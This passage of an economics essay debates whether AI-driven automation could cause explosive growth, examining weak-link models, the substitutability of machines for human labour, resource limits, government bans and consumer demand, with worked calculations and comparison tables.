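Binder accepts that the cost disease would continue, making babysitting and singing very expensive relative to manufactured goods if people still did them. But a steel mill doesn't buy babysitting, so the price of babysitting cannot slow steel production. In Restrepo's terms, babysitting is supplementary work and smelting is a bottleneck. McCluskey similarly suggests in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) that machines may never take over dementia care or sport, but that industrial expansion does not need either.

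Trammell and Korinek describe an economy of this kind. Machines can make more machines without any help, but consumer goods still need people:

consumption = (machines that serve consumers)^α × people^(1 − α)

If α is 0.3 and the number of machines grows by 50 percent a year, consumption grows by about 13 percent a year. In this formula, the elasticity of substitution between machines and people, σ, is 1. If σ is below 1, consumption approaches a ceiling as the number of machines grows.

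The reply therefore holds for steel and electricity but not necessarily for living standards. Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as world GDP growing by more than 30 percent a year, while Binder counts physical output, so he and an economist who expects modest GDP growth could both be right.

The reply also requires that no human work remain anywhere in the chain from mine to finished factory. If machines built all of a factory except the wiring, the wiring could come to make up most of the cost, as the part that still needed people did in Baumol's example of a television broadcast. Growth would then depend on the number of electricians.

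### One task in 20

Binder responds that even if people still have to do one task in 20, production can grow twentyfold before it needs more workers, because everyone freed from the other 19 tasks can help with the last one. If 100 workers are spread evenly over 20 tasks, each task has five workers. Once machines take over 19 tasks, all 100 workers can do the last one, 20 times as many as before. Production would take a little over four years to grow twentyfold if it doubled every year, or nearly nine years if it doubled every two years. Binder expects engineers to have automated the last task by then.

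The calculation assumes that an accountant who takes up wiring is immediately as good as an electrician. If each newcomer does a quarter as much as an experienced worker, the last task has the equivalent of 29 experienced workers, and production can grow only about sixfold. Training takes years, and it would have to keep up with factories that double every year or two. Physical work also has to be done in a particular place, so an unemployed clerk in Manila cannot fix a power line in Texas without getting a visa and moving there.

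The weak-link model allows a more general test. If machines produce unlimited amounts of everything in the other 19 tasks, output can rise by a factor of

20^(σ/(1 − σ)) × (workers on the last task / original workers on it)

| σ between tasks | Nobody moves to the last task | Everyone moves, newcomers a quarter as productive | Everyone moves and is fully productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6 | 20 |
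| 0.3 | 4 | 21 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 115 | 400 |

Binder's twentyfold figure comes from the weak-link model with the harshest value of σ and the easiest movement of workers. At σ = 0.3, growth could still be about twentyfold if workers new to the last task were only a quarter as productive as those already doing it. The earlier table of weak links gave 43 for full movement because workers there earned only 60 percent of income to begin with, which left fewer of them to move. These figures also depend on workers on the last task having all the tools they need.

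The weak-link model broadly supports the calculation, as long as a reasonable number of workers can move to the last task, but it doesn't suggest that growth would continue at that pace once everyone who can do that task is doing it.

Output could grow much less if people kept a larger share of tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a future in which AI is too unreliable to work unsupervised and people still do a quarter of tasks. With σ at one-third, output could then rise only eightfold, even if everyone moved into those tasks. Spread over a decade, that is 23 percent a year, which is below their threshold for explosive growth.

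### Land, energy and minerals

Machines cannot make land, so the cost disease could eventually move from labour to natural resources. Trammell and Korinek put their share of income below 5 percent and find that it is not appreciably rising. If σ between these resources and everything else is 1,

long-run growth = growth of technology / share of income going to inputs that nobody can make more of

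Suppose technology improves by 1 percent a year. Labour and land together now receive about two-thirds of income, so growth is 1.5 percent. If machines replace labour and only land's 5 percent share remains, growth is 20 percent.

But the result depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between resources and other inputs. If land and other resources are complements to everything else, with σ at 0.5 and a resource share of 5 percent, unlimited machines could raise output only twentyfold for a given supply of resources. At σ = 0.3, the ceiling is less than fourfold. *The AI Industrial Explosion* doesn't test this because it counts only equipment and structures as capital, so land never becomes scarce in its model.

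However, the supply of usable land and energy can grow a great deal. Erdil and Besiroglu report that towns and buildings cover only about 1.5 million of the Earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. They conclude that land and energy leave room for output to grow about a hundredfold even if efficiency never improves. At 30 percent a year, that growth would take less than 18 years, and at one doubling a year, less than seven. Explosive growth is therefore possible, but it could not last long on this planet with today's methods.

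Most minerals would do little to limit growth before that point. Mining is only about 1 percent of output, so even large increases in its cost would slow growth only slightly. Iron ore is plentiful at any scale that matters here. Copper is the hardest of the major metals to supply. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that mining it would take about twice as much capital per tonne in an economy five times as large as today's, and more than three times as much in one ten times as large. Beyond that, miners would approach ore so poor that the copper is locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting it could take hundreds of times as much energy. Aluminium could replace copper in most wiring, since an aluminium cable that carries the same current is thicker but weighs half as much.

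Oil would run short much earlier, because building enough capital for a fourfold expansion would use up most of the reserves. Coal would last longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. If the automated economy ran on solar power and batteries instead, with plants working day and night and everything reinvested, its doubling time would rise from 11 months to about 18 months. With nuclear power, it would be about 17 months.

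### Governments and customers

Governments could forbid automation. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that a ban would last, because the gains from automating would be so large. They cite Britain, which banned the export of some industrial machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Smugglers took machines, blueprints and workers abroad from the 1780s to the 1840s, until the government gave up. Binder adds that if one country refused to automate, a rival with a two-year head start could produce four times as much.

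The British example is about keeping a technology from foreigners, which differs from deciding not to use it at home. Many countries have restricted nuclear power for decades despite its value. Erdil and Besiroglu consider nuclear weapons a better comparison because states that gave up AI would lose military strength as well as income.

Ordinary red tape would slow growth much less than refusing permission for mines, power lines and factories altogether. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the doubling time with full reinvestment would be only about 17 months even if new buildings took four years to complete, with an effective delay of two years. Local opponents often manage to block such projects entirely now.

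Growth also requires demand for the output. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That is a lot of unmet demand, but only a little over three doublings. After that, growth would depend on new wants, such as custom-built mansions, or on governments and companies that wanted larger industries than their rivals.

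People might also insist that humans do certain tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu suppose that this applies to 5 to 10 percent of tasks and that σ is 0.7. If all workers moved to those tasks, output could still rise about 2,000-fold to 20,000-fold. That estimate seems too optimistic, since nobody knows what σ would be at such extremes. At σ = 0.3, the range would be about 27-fold to 72-fold, which is still enough for a decade or more of explosive growth.

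### The assumptions that divide the two sides

| | Weak-link economists | Researchers who expect explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Human tasks in mining, construction and manufacturing | Some remain for decades | Machines take over all or nearly all of them |
| Pace of automation | A steady fraction of the remaining tasks each year | Fast enough to reach the last task |
| Main source of growth | Machines improve and do more tasks | Machines multiply |
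| Displaced workers | Their move to the remaining tasks raises output once | Their move buys time to automate those tasks |
| Measure of growth | GDP | GDP for some, physical output for Binder |

Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3 in their baseline, and Erdil and Besiroglu still find large gains at one-third, so the value of σ is not the main disagreement. A low σ limits growth only while some necessary task still needs people or another input that is hard to expand.

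The pace of automation matters more. In the weak-link model with σ at 0.5, growth stays at 2 percent a year if machines take over 1 percent of the *remaining* tasks each year. If they take over 1 percent of the *original* tasks each year instead, growth also starts at 2 percent, but it reaches 4 percent when half the tasks are left and 20 percent when a tenth are left. After ten years, the growth rates would be 2.0 and 2.2 percent, too close to tell apart in the statistics. Erdil and Besiroglu expect something like the second pattern, with most of the gain coming at the end.

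The historical estimates fit better with machines taking over a steady fraction of the remaining tasks each year. In Jones and Tonetti's ChatGPT estimates for private business, machines took over 0.9 percent of all tasks a year between 1950 and 1975, and only 0.4 percent a year after 2000. But these estimates cover machines that engineers had to design for one job at a time. A robot that could learn any manual job would break the pattern, because a single invention would open up thousands of tasks at once. Robots in 2026 still fail too often in unfamiliar places to be evidence that this has begun.

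The two sides are closer on what would follow if it did happen. Jones also expects faster growth once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth this century at only about even, assuming AI can do nearly all work. They rate each of nine objections as unlikely or very unlikely to prevent it, but the chance that at least one does is higher. If five independent obstacles each had a one-in-five chance of preventing it, for example, the chance that none did would be only 33 percent. They think the real odds are better than this calculation implies, because AI good enough to get around one obstacle would probably be good at getting around the others.
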